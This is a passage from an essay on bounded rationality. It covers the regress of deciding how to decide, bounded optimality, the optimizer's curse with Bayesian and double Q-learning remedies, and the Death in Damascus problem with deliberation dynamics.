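Lipman wants to know whether the list is ever complete, meaning that it includes every way to reduce the agent's uncertainty about its options. Repeating the steps once for each whole number may not be enough. For example, a plan might use one computation from the first round, then one from the second, and so on without end. The agent could begin this plan, but no round adds it to the list, because it needs computations from all of them. Lipman therefore takes everything on the list after infinitely many rounds, adds the missing plans, and keeps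 going. He proves that the list eventually stops growing under this process, which is called transfinite because it continues past infinity.

The proof needs fairly weak assumptions. Adding options must not change how the agent regards those already listed, and there must be a limit, which can be infinite, on how many rounds' worth of uncertainty a single computation can address. The transfinite part is unnecessary for an agent with a limited number of thinking steps if each step has finitely many possible results and addresses uncertainty from at most a fixed finite number of rounds, as is the case for most realistic agents.

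Only the theorist has to think through this series, in order to describe the agent's situation completely. Lipman then assumes that the agent takes whichever option looks best to it, meaning the one with the highest current estimate. The options include every available way of thinking further. He argues that we have no alternative to this assumption, since nothing else would explain why an agent who sees one option as best would choose another.

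This solves the regress for someone modeling an agent, but it doesn't help the agent much. Lipman takes the estimates as given and allows that they may be badly wrong, and his proof doesn't show how to construct the list. He also notes that the way a problem is presented could affect the estimates. An agent with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the strategy in row 2 is always better than the one in row 1, but it may not notice if the better strategy is in row 20,000.

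Lipman's result is compatible with Mongin's. Mongin examines whether the best decision stays the same as the theory includes more of the costs of deciding, while Lipman shows that there is a complete set of options from which the agent can choose whatever looks best. Thorstad objects that the further such a series goes, the less its problems resemble those a bounded agent faces. He prefers to evaluate each level separately, so that a choice of how much to save is rational if no other amount has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way does better once the costs of deciding are included. Most agents face only the first few levels, and the person saving for retirement doesn't need to solve them all together.

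### When consulting the theory is a mistake

Icard traces part of the worry about regress to three claims that can't all be true:

1. In any situation, we can consult decision theory to decide what to do.
2. Consulting the theory is a form of deliberation.
3. In some situations, the theory recommends not deliberating at all.

A driver is approaching a fork at high speed and hasn't decided which highway to take. She should pick one immediately. If she consults a theory to learn this, she is already deliberating, which the theory advises against. Icard gives up the first claim.

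A related puzzle concerns the walker from the first section, who can go left, go right, or calculate which way is better and then go that way. Schwarz (2017), in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, gives an argument that calculating is never the best option if it has any cost. If the cost is a fixed amount k, and q is the walker's credence that the calculation will lead left, then

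EU(Calculate) = q · EU(Left) + (1 − q) · EU(Right) − k

A weighted average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers in it, and we also subtract a penalty, k, for calculating. So at least one of going left and going right must be better than calculating. For instance, if Left is worth 10, Right is worth 6, q is 0.5 and k is 1, calculating is worth only 7.

Schwarz's argument assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world, because it depends only on the walker's credences and utilities. One of the two responses he discusses is to separate acts, such as going left, from processes for choosing an act, such as calculating or trusting one's instincts. We could then compare calculating only with other processes. But this seems to restart the regress, because the walker would need a process for choosing a process. And if people can simply choose a process,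 it isn't clear why they can't simply choose to go left. Schwarz is not convinced, though he thinks someone might be able to rescue the response.

The other response is that the argument is about an ideal agent, which has no use for calculation. When we ask whether to calculate, we have a bounded agent in mind, and Schwarz says we need a good model of bounded agents before we can answer.

This response seems right. The formula uses the exact values of 10 and 6 but treats the walker as equally likely to go either way. That ignores the connection between the result and the values, because a correct calculation leads left only if left is better. Suppose the walker knows that one path is worth 10 and the other 6, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Guessing is worth 8 and calculating is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the walker should calculate.

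Icard thinks we can still use the theory if we distinguish three purposes:

- **Design.** Someone building a robot to get through a maze can compare the routes, find the best one and program the robot to take it.
- **Assessment.** Someone watching a person in the maze can say afterwards that they should have turned left at the start. The person may have had no way to know this, but hearing it can help them next time.
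- **Deliberation.** The person in the maze needs advice they can follow, such as always trying the leftmost path first and going back when it is blocked. They should consider only steps they know how to take.

The three claims conflict only in deliberation. A designer or an assessor can use the theory to study the driver at the fork without slowing her down.

But a real agent still needs a way to stop thinking. Icard suggests a check that takes little computation, runs constantly, and has only two results, "think" and "act". It could depend on a few simple cues, such as the stakes and the time left. When the result is "think", the agent can think about anything, including how best to think, and then the check runs again. The agent can think about its own thinking at as many levels as it likes, but it never has to deliberate about whether to run the check, because the check works like a reflex.

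This shows how an agent could think about its own thinking without an endless regress. Icard expected such agents to perform well but left the testing for later. A badly tuned reflex can make an agent hesitate at every choice or rush into buying a house. The agent can't judge the tuning while the check is running, so we need to evaluate the whole system from outside.

### Judging programs instead of actions

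Russell and Subramanian provide a standard for doing this, called bounded optimality. They start with a machine M, which can run a certain set of programs, and a set of environments the machine might face, each with a probability. Here V(l, M, E) is how well things turn out if program l runs on machine M in environment E. The best program is

l* = argmaxₗ Σ_E p(E) · V(l, M, E)

That is, we multiply each environment's probability by the program's score there, add up the results, and choose the program with the highest total. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs such a program. The "argmax" covers only programs that this machine can run, so the machine can always meet the standard.

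In their chess example, a perfectly rational player would always choose the move that maximized its expected tournament score. They claim that no program on an ordinary computer can do this, because calculating the best move takes time and the player can run out of time and lose. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (2 to the power of about 67 million), so at least one of them must have the highest expected score against a given set of opponents. That program meets their standard.

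Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail. It reads the address on each piece and sends the piece to a bin. The machine jams if it hasn't sorted or rejected a piece before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, each with a known running time and quality. When time runs out, it uses the result of the best procedure it has finished.

Suppose a quick procedure takes one second and has a quality of 0.5, while a careful one takes four seconds and has a quality of 0.9. An unread piece scores 0. This table uses these illustrative numbers to compare four programs:

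| Program | Next piece always arrives after 3 seconds | Next piece equally likely at any time within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Careful only | 0 | 0.54 |
| Quick, then careful | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Careful, then quick | 0 | 0.54 |

The program that starts with the quick procedure finishes it after one second and the careful one after five. With an unpredictable deadline, it has a 40% chance of finishing only the quick procedure and a 50% chance of finishing both, so its expected score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

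Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline is known, no sequence can beat the single best procedure that finishes in time. The same is true if there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the result's value by a fixed amount. In that case the machine should use the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay. When the deadline is uncertain, as it usually is for the mail sorter, a sequence can do better than any single procedure.

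The sorter runs the quick procedure and then the careful one on every piece, so it never decides how to decide. A more complicated program could first examine the handwriting and choose a procedure, but the time this took would count toward its score like any other time. The same goes for a program that reasoned about how to reason. One score accounts for the time spent at every level the program actually uses, so we don't need a separate decision problem for each level. By this standard, Icard's metareasoner is the best of his eight agents, since its average already includes the penalty for using the rule.

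Strict bounded optimality is hard to achieve and depends on the details of the machine, since a small increase in speed might make a different program the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this weaker standard if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any program does on the original machine, once the problems are hard enough. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms by how fast their running time grows.

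The weaker standard makes it possible to build what Russell and Subramanian call universal programs, which meet the standard under any kind of time pressure. For example, if we have a good program for any known deadline, we can run the one-second version, then the two-second version, then the four-second version and so on, keeping the latest result. After 14 seconds, the four-second version has finished and the eight-second version is still running. Once the first run is over, the longest finished run is always more than a quarter of the time elapsed, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing the deadline.

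This makes such programs useful as parts of larger systems, but the standard is loose. A factor of four means giving a chess player with two minutes left another six, and the definition would also allow a factor of a million.

### The best policy and the best action

A policy specifies what an agent will do in every situation. For an agent with unlimited computation, the Bellman equation implies that following the best policy is the same as taking the best action in every situation. King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, points out that the two can differ when the agent has to compute its policy and the resources this uses matter.

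King's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles data and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent sees a scrambled string and has to guess how many times the letter "e" appears in the original. The original has 128 characters, each equally likely to be any of sixteen symbols, so the agent should expect about 8. (King gives 32, but this comes from dividing the number of bits by sixteen, and each character takes up four bits.) For one string King generated, the answer is 10.

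The best action for that string is to say 10. But the best policy almost certainly says 8, because no program can store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and this one is no more likely to come up than any other. A commenter objected that several originals might produce the same scrambled string, which would leave the right answer undefined. King accepted this and suggested a random scrambling that gives each original a different result, which makes the argument work.

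King concludes that we can call a bounded agent's whole policy rational, but not a single action. Thorstad would disagree. In his example, someone booking a hotel for a conference takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Thorstad says her way of choosing may have been rational but the booking wasn't, since a better room was available and she would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out.

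These views can be reconciled. King is right that we can't criticize an agent for saying 8 just because 10 has a higher exact expected utility. But we can still say that 10 would have been better, which is sometimes useful to know. The hotel guest, for example, might allow six miles next time, but the agent guessing about scrambled strings has nothing to change, because knowing the answer for one string doesn't help with the next.

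### Does the designer have the same problem?

One objection is that somebody has to find the best program. Searching through 2 to the power of 67 million programs is much harder than choosing a chess move, and Russell and Subramanian admit they can't yet identify the best one for their 8-megabyte computer. The designer also has limited time and has to decide when to stop searching, so the regress seems to have moved from the agent to the designer.

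This is partly true, but the designer is in a better position because the agent uses up utility by thinking on every decision, whereas the designer does so once for a program that may run many times. Suppose finding Icard's sampling rule used up 500 units of utility. The rule gains 1.1 units per decision over the best fixed number of samples, so it would recover the 500 after 455 decisions. If finding the rule took twice as much utility, it would need twice as many decisions, which matters little to an agent that makes thousands.

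The standard also doesn't require anyone to know which program is best. We can treat the designer as another bounded agent and compare their design method with others they could have used. That comparison has an answer even if the designer never considers it, just as one sorting program can be better than another even if the computer running them can't evaluate either. An approximate solution to the designer's practical problem can be very useful. Some processes that improve programs, such as learning by trial and error, involve no deliberation.

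However, the designer has to specify which environments the agent will face and how likely each one is. If the mail sorter's designer assumes that pieces arrive every ten seconds and they actually arrive every three, the careful-only program will jam the machine every time, and more computing power won't correct the assumption.

The standard also becomes less helpful as the set of environments gets smaller. For a single bet on one digit of pi, the bounded-optimal program prints the right digit, which doesn't help a contestant who doesn't know what that digit is. The standard is more helpful when the same program has to handle more digits than it can store.

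Many important decisions are more like the single bet. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may never face that choice again, so they can't spread the effort of finding a good method over hundreds of similar decisions. They can still use a method that has worked for other large decisions, such as changing careers or buying a house, but they have to judge how similar those decisions are to this one and how long to think about it.

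## Picking the project with the highest estimate: why the winner disappoints

Once an agent stops thinking, it usually takes the option with the highest current estimate. In 2006 the decision analysts Smith and Winkler showed that this leads to predictable disappointment. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. They called this the optimizer's curse.

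Suppose a firm is choosing between two projects, each with an exact expected utility of 100. It can't afford a full analysis, so it commissions a quick study of each. Each study is equally likely to come out 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the other. The studies are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. The firm picks the project with the higher estimate.

| Estimate of first project | Estimate of second project | Probability | Estimate of chosen project | Error |
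|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | 0.25 | 110 | +10 |
| 110 | 90 | 0.25 | 110 | +10 |
| 90 | 110 | 0.25 | 110 | +10 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.25 | 90 | −10 |

The average error in the last column is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The firm will expect 105 on average and get 100, although nothing was wrong with either study. Choosing the higher figure tends to pick a study that erred upward.

### How large the disappointment is

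Ben-Haim gives a short proof for any number of options. Let b be the option with the highest exact expected utility, EU, and let c be the option the agent chooses, which has the highest estimate, V.

1. The agent chose c for its estimate, so V(c) ≥ V(b).
2. No option is better than b, so EU(c) ≤ EU(b).
3. It follows that V(c) − EU(c) ≥ V(b) − EU(b). In other words, the chosen option's estimate is always at least as much too high as the best option's.
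4. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, and b's estimate is unbiased, so the right side averages zero. The left side therefore averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if another option's estimate is ever higher than b's.

Smith and Winkler worked out the size of the effect for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1:

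| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If the errors in a firm's estimates have a standard deviation of $1 million, and it picks the project with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones, it should expect to make $1.54 million less than that estimate. With thirty projects, the shortfall is about $2 million.

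The effect is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with equal gaps between their exact values. The original results were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, so this table uses the figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007):

| Gap between neighboring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
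|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

For a gap of 1, the 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. The lower figure matches a different quantity, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option. The remaining 0.32 is how much the agent loses on average by sometimes choosing a worse option.

These figures also assume that the errors are independent. Two plans for developing the same oil field may rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, both plans look too good, but neither gains an advantage. In the two-project example, the average overestimate would be zero if the two errors were always in the same direction, and 10 if they were always in opposite directions.

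*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that Brown had already found the effect in companies' investment plans in 1974. If a firm considers many projects and selects a few, those few will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. In 1984 Harrison and March called the gap between result and estimate "postdecision surprise", and showed that it tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is high or there are many alternatives. Thaler applies this to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the more likely the person it hires is to fall short of its expectations, but the better its choice will be, so the disappointment is no reason to consider fewer options.

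Thaler mainly discusses the closely related winner's curse in auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one object. In one set of experiments, business students bid for jars worth $8 each. Although their average estimate was only $5.13, the average winning bid was $10.01, because the students who won were mostly those who had guessed too high.

### When the second-highest estimate is better

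If all the estimates are equally reliable, the curse may affect the agent's expectations but not its choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is excessive optimism about the result, not a bad decision. The firm with two equally good projects, for example, should expect to earn less than the winning estimate, but it has no reason to switch.

The choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value and combine it, using Bayes' rule, with what the agent expected beforehand. Suppose that before any study, the agent's credences about a project's value follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance p. If the study's error is also normal, with mean zero and variance s, the corrected estimate is

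m + [p / (p + s)] · (V − m)

The fraction is the weight the agent gives to the study. It is close to 1 if the study's error is small compared with how much projects differ, and close to 0 if the study is mostly noise.

Suppose projects of this kind have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 4. A rough study puts project A at 10, and a more careful one puts project B at 6.

| Project | Raw estimate | Error variance | Weight on the study | Corrected estimate |
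|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50 | 3.0 |

B now ranks above A. A true value of 10 would be five standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens, while the rough study is often off by 3 or 4. Most of A's apparent advantage is therefore probably error. A would need a raw estimate above 12 to beat B.

An agent that accepts these figures and still chooses A is making a mistake, because its own beliefs imply that A is worth 0.5 less than B on average. "Take the option with the highest estimate" is therefore incomplete advice until we know whether the estimates are raw or corrected. The correction takes one line of arithmetic, so even a busy agent has little excuse for leaving it out.

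A high but unreliable estimate can justify investigating an option even when it doesn't justify choosing it. After the correction, A's value is still more uncertain than B's, with a variance of 3 compared with 2. By the formula for the value of computation, finding out exactly what A is worth would gain about 0.47, compared with about 0.35 for B. If a full study of A would use up less than 0.47, the agent should do one before settling for B.

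### Estimates as evidence

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls this solution "rather straightforward", and in theory it is. The curse comes from assuming that if estimates are unbiased, projects estimated at 10 will be worth 10 on average. "Unbiased" means only that the estimates for projects really worth 2, for example, will average 2. Under the assumptions above, projects with a rough estimate of 10 are worth 2.5 on average. The agent can see the estimates but not the values, so it needs this second average. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning".

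A corrected estimate is what the agent should expect an option to be worth, given everything its studies found. This holds for every option and any set of findings, so it also holds for the option with the highest corrected estimate. The agent will still be disappointed sometimes, but pleasant surprises will balance the disappointments on average.

On this classical reply, the curse isn't a problem for expected utility theory. An ideal agent's expected utilities already reflect all its evidence, including evidence about how reliable its studies are. The curse affects only agents that mistake the result of a rough analysis for an expected utility.

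The reply is correct, but it requires the agent to have a sound view of its own errors. Ben-Haim asks of the probability distributions in the correction, "where do you get these pdf's?" The agent has to estimate how much projects vary and how far its studies tend to be off, and it can get these wrong too. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the example above:

| Assumption changed | Corrected A | Corrected B | Choice |
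|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.0 | B |
| Prior variance is 12, not 4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |
| Prior mean is 4, not 0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | A |
| Error variance of A's study is 6, not 12 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |

Each of these changes reverses the choice, and none would look absurd to a firm that had carried out only a few projects.

A rough correction can greatly improve an agent's expectations even if it isn't accurate enough to settle a close choice. Suppose the original assumptions are right, but the agent wrongly uses a prior variance of 12. It will choose A and expect 5.0. This choice loses only 0.5 compared with B, and 5.0 is much closer to the right figure of 2.5 than the raw estimate of 10 was. One reader therefore went too far in objecting to Muehlhauser that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem.

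The correction works best if the agent can check the assumptions behind it. Another of Muehlhauser's readers invented a game with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. The others are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. All nine actually held 45 coins, although the box marked 60 looks best. A player could have suspected this, because the dice alone produce errors with a variance of 66.5 and the nine labels have a variance of 71.5, so the boxes themselves probably differ very little. Correcting the label of 60 toward the average label of 48.6 gives about 49, just below the 50 in the first box. The player can make this correction only by knowing from the rules how large the errors are, and few firms know that much about their consultants.

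Even companies with plenty of data find it difficult to choose a prior. Online platforms run many experiments and launch the changes that score best, and selecting them this way makes them look better than they are. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the same experiments are used both to select the winners and to measure them. They propose adjusting the correction separately for each experiment to reduce the harm from a poor prior.

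People often fail to make such corrections even when they know all the numbers. In an experiment that Thaler describes, a buyer bids for a company that is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know its value and accept any bid at or above it. If they accept $60, the company is worth $30 to them on average and therefore $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. An accepted bid always loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best choice is not to bid. Of 69 business students who played twenty rounds with feedback, only five learned to bid a dollar or less. In a separate auction experiment, construction managers did no better than students, though their firms would soon have gone bankrupt if they had bid like that at work. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their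 own business but didn't carry over to the laboratory.

### A fresh estimate of the winner

Another remedy, which doesn't need a prior, is for the agent to estimate the chosen option's value again and ignore the first estimate. If the error in the new estimate is unbiased and independent of the error that helped the option win, the new estimate will be right on average.

Computer scientists came to this idea through programs that learn by trial and error. In a method called Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each situation s. After every action, it moves the estimate toward

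r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula includes the highest of several noisy estimates, so its result tends to be too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this observation to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. The program then uses the inflated result to estimate the value of earlier situations, so the error spreads to those estimates too.

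This can change the program's choices even if all its estimates are equally reliable. Suppose one path leads to a sure 100, and another leads to a choice between two options worth 98 each. If the estimate of each option is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal chance, the higher estimate averages 103, so the worse path looks better on average. In the theory of bounded rational inductive agents, an agent must avoid overestimation in the long run to count as rational.

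In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a solution called double Q-learning. The program learns two sets of estimates from separate experience, and uses one set to pick the best-looking action and the other to value that action. *Double Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning with an Extension to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes his test of the idea on roulette. There are 170 possible bets, each losing about 5 cents per dollar on average, so the best action is not to play. But a program that has tried every bet a few times will have done well on some of them, so the highest of its 170 estimates can easily be a profit.

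*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) notes that the fresh estimate is also biased, because it tends to be lower than the value of the best action. In Smith and Winkler's simulation with a gap of 1, the best option is worth 1, the winning estimate averages 1.22, and a fresh estimate of the winning option would average 0.68. The fresh estimate is too low for the best option, but it is correct on average for the option the agent chose.

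The method also depends on keeping the two sets of estimates separate. A popular version for neural networks, Double DQN, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second network. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the copy shares many of the network's errors, so some overestimation remains. They trained two sets of estimates, each on different samples of the program's experience. Across 57 Atari games, their program overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of them.

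Separate data isn't enough if both estimates make the same systematic mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies programs that assign refugees to cities. These programs use a statistical model to predict each person's chance of finding work in each city, choose the assignment with the best predictions, and then often use predictions to report how much employment will rise. The researchers created artificial data in which no assignment could do better than chance. The standard evaluation still showed gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range that earlier work had reported for real refugees.

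They also show that the problem can persist even if the model is accurate on past data, past assignments were random, and a second model trained on separate data does the evaluation. Statistical models commonly pull their predictions toward zero where they have few examples. If a city is especially bad for a small group, both models may underestimate how bad it is, so the program will send those people there and the second model will overestimate how well they will do. Matching refugees to cities can still help. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams behind the earlier work measured the gains without relying on predicted outcomes and found that there were some.

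Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested both remedies on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current instructions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

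Hu and Tang also tried a Bayesian rule that used a prior from pilot runs and kept a rewrite only if its corrected gain was positive. With 16 questions, it ended about 2 points below the simple rule on average, a difference that could be due to chance. It did clearly worse on math problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run. This supports the worry about needing a sound view of one's own errors, but it isn't a clean test of Smith and Winkler's correction, because the models reused the same questions every round. A lucky score for the current instructions therefore also raised the score that later rewrites had to beat, which may have made the simple rule more cautious than it looks.

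When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, the reported gain was no longer too high on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. But a typical gain is also about 5.7 points, so you often can't tell from a single check of this size whether the model has improved.

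## Death in Damascus: estimates that change during deliberation

The firm in the last section should expect its chosen project to do worse than estimated, because the highest estimate usually includes some luck. An option can also look worse once it becomes the favorite, even if nobody has made an error. The standard example is Death in Damascus (Gibbard and Harper, 1978).

A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that seeing him in Damascus was a surprise because their appointment was always in Aleppo.

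Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book based on excellent predictions made weeks earlier. The man dies if he is in the city listed for him and survives otherwise. Nothing he does now can change the entry. But he knows the predictions are excellent, so if he leans toward Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. If he leans toward Damascus, he likewise has a reason to go to Aleppo.

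Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of the story to the ninth century, long before philosophers took it up. The predictor can also be an ordinary person. A footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who has studied their habits faces much the same problem, as does a buyer whose choice the seller can predict.

### One calculation from fixed beliefs

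Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the usual picture of rational choice as static. In this picture, the agent maximizes expected utility given its current beliefs and desires. Apart from doing that calculation, it deliberates only to set up the problem, before the theory applies.

Arbital's *Death in Damascus* applies this picture to the man. Suppose he normally had only a 0.01% chance of suddenly traveling to Aleppo. When Death announces the appointment, he concludes that the appointment is 99.99% likely to be in Damascus, and he flees. He reaches this conclusion quickly, but he has reason to doubt it before he leaves, because if he is about to go to Aleppo, a good predictor probably foresaw it.

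The calculation follows causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by the agent's credences in facts that its act can't influence, such as the entry in the book. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Under the evidential theory, the man should expect to meet Death wherever he goes, so he should stay where he is and avoid the ride. The case is harder for the causal theory, because the credences it uses depend on what the man thinks he will do.

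### Leaning one way, then back

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that produces information. The agent starts with some inclination toward each act and estimates what the acts are worth, given the evidence its inclinations provide. It then shifts toward the acts that look better and repeats the process until its inclinations stop changing.

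Suppose survival is worth 1 to the man, death is worth 0, and traveling to Aleppo lowers either figure by 0.2. Let p be his inclination to go to Aleppo, from 0 to 1. He trusts the book completely, so p is also his credence that Death will be there. The two cities are then worth

V(Aleppo) = (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p

V(Damascus) = p

If he starts at p = 0.7, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.7. He shouldn't immediately become certain that he will stay, because p would then be 0, Aleppo would be worth 0.8 and Damascus 0, and he would switch to being certain that he will go. Moving only part of the way can stop these swings. Skyrms has a better reason for doing so, which is that someone who thinks they may change their mind isn't certain what they will do.

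How far to move depends on the rule. One that Skyrms has used is called Nash dynamics, and the online simulation *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008) gives its formula. The first step is to work out the value of the status quo, which is the average value of the acts, weighted by the agent's inclinations. At p = 0.7 this is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28. Each act then gets a score, Cov(a), equal to the amount by which its value exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. Damascus scores 0.70 − 0.28 = 0.42 and Aleppo scores 0. The new inclination toward act a is

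p′(a) = [k · p(a) + Cov(a)] / [k + the sum of all the scores]

where k is a constant that makes the agent move more slowly the larger it is. With k = 1, the man's inclination toward Aleppo falls to (0.7 + 0) / (1 + 0.42), or about 0.49. Repeating the rule gives:

| Steps taken | Inclination toward Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.307 | 0.493 |
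| 2 | 0.452 | 0.348 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.369 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.402 |

The inclination approaches 0.4, where each city is worth 0.4 and neither score is above 0, so the rule does not change it further. A man who started on the other side, at 0.1, would move to about 0.42 in his first step and end up at the same point.

The speed of adjustment affects whether the man's inclination settles. With k = 10, the first step goes only to 0.67. With k = 0.1, the first step overshoots to 0.13, the second goes to 0.85, and his inclination ends up swinging between about 0.10 and 0.86 forever. Armendt notes that in Death in Damascus the inclination will settle if the agent adjusts it continuously and always toward acts that are better than the status quo. An agent that adjusts in separate steps may oscillate, but it will still settle if the steps shrink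 suitably over time.

The resting point also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the book is right 90% of the time, the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8p, and his inclination p settles at 0.375. His credence about Death is still 0.4 at that point, because that is the only value that makes the cities equally good. If the book is right only 55% of the time, this credence can't fall below 0.45, so Damascus is always better and he can stay there.

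In the omelet and chess examples, the exact expected utility stayed fixed, and more thought could bring the current estimate closer to it. In Death in Damascus, the exact expected utility changes as the man deliberates, because it depends on his evidence. Each calculation shifts his inclination, which is evidence about the book. His answer keeps changing even though his arithmetic is right at every step, given his credences at that moment, so it is unclear which of his estimates he should act on.

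### Only settled estimates

One answer is that he should act only on the last estimate. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from a maxim from an Edith Piaf song, that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their decisions. He tests it on an example by Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pushing is worth 0.

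Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, so pushing seems to be worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But pushing would be strong evidence that he is one, so once he is sure he will push, his credence rises to 0.9 and pushing is worth −89. If he changes his mind and becomes sure he won't push, he can also be sure he isn't a psychopath, so pushing looks good again and he regrets that decision too.

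His estimates settle when his credence in being a psychopath is 1/11, which makes pushing worth 0 and requires a credence of about 0.10 that he will push. (Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, apparently because of arithmetic slips.) Arntzenius holds that a rational person's credences are always at such a resting point. He regards the step-by-step process merely as an aid to seeing that a resting point exists, because an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences and so would not need to work toward the right ones. At least one resting point exists whenever there are finitely many acts and states and the rule for adjusting credences is continuous. If there are several, Arntzenius picks one with the highest utility.

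By this theory, the man in Damascus should have a credence of 0.4 that he will go to Aleppo and 0.6 that he will stay. Arntzenius calls this a mixed decision. It consists entirely of credences, unlike a plan to let a random device choose, and the theory doesn't evaluate the acts themselves. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases the proposal also depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers an alternative by the philosopher James Joyce.

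Joyce set out his view in 2012. As Armendt explains it, an agent must take in all the relevant information it can get without giving anything up before deciding. Deliberation keeps supplying such information until the estimates settle, so the agent shouldn't choose based on earlier estimates. Once the estimates settle, the remaining options are tied and the agent can pick any of them. Unlike Arntzenius's theory, Joyce's permits particular acts, so the man may either go or stay.

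Picking arbitrarily creates a problem if Death can predict how people break ties. Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that Skyrms's model values a state of indecision at the average value of the options, which is 0.4 for the man at the resting point. But suppose the book correctly lists the city he will pick even when he picks on a whim. He is then certain to die, and if he rides to Aleppo four times in ten, his indecision is really worth 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08. Either city looks better to him than staying undecided, but neither will look best once he has settled on it, so no state is stable.

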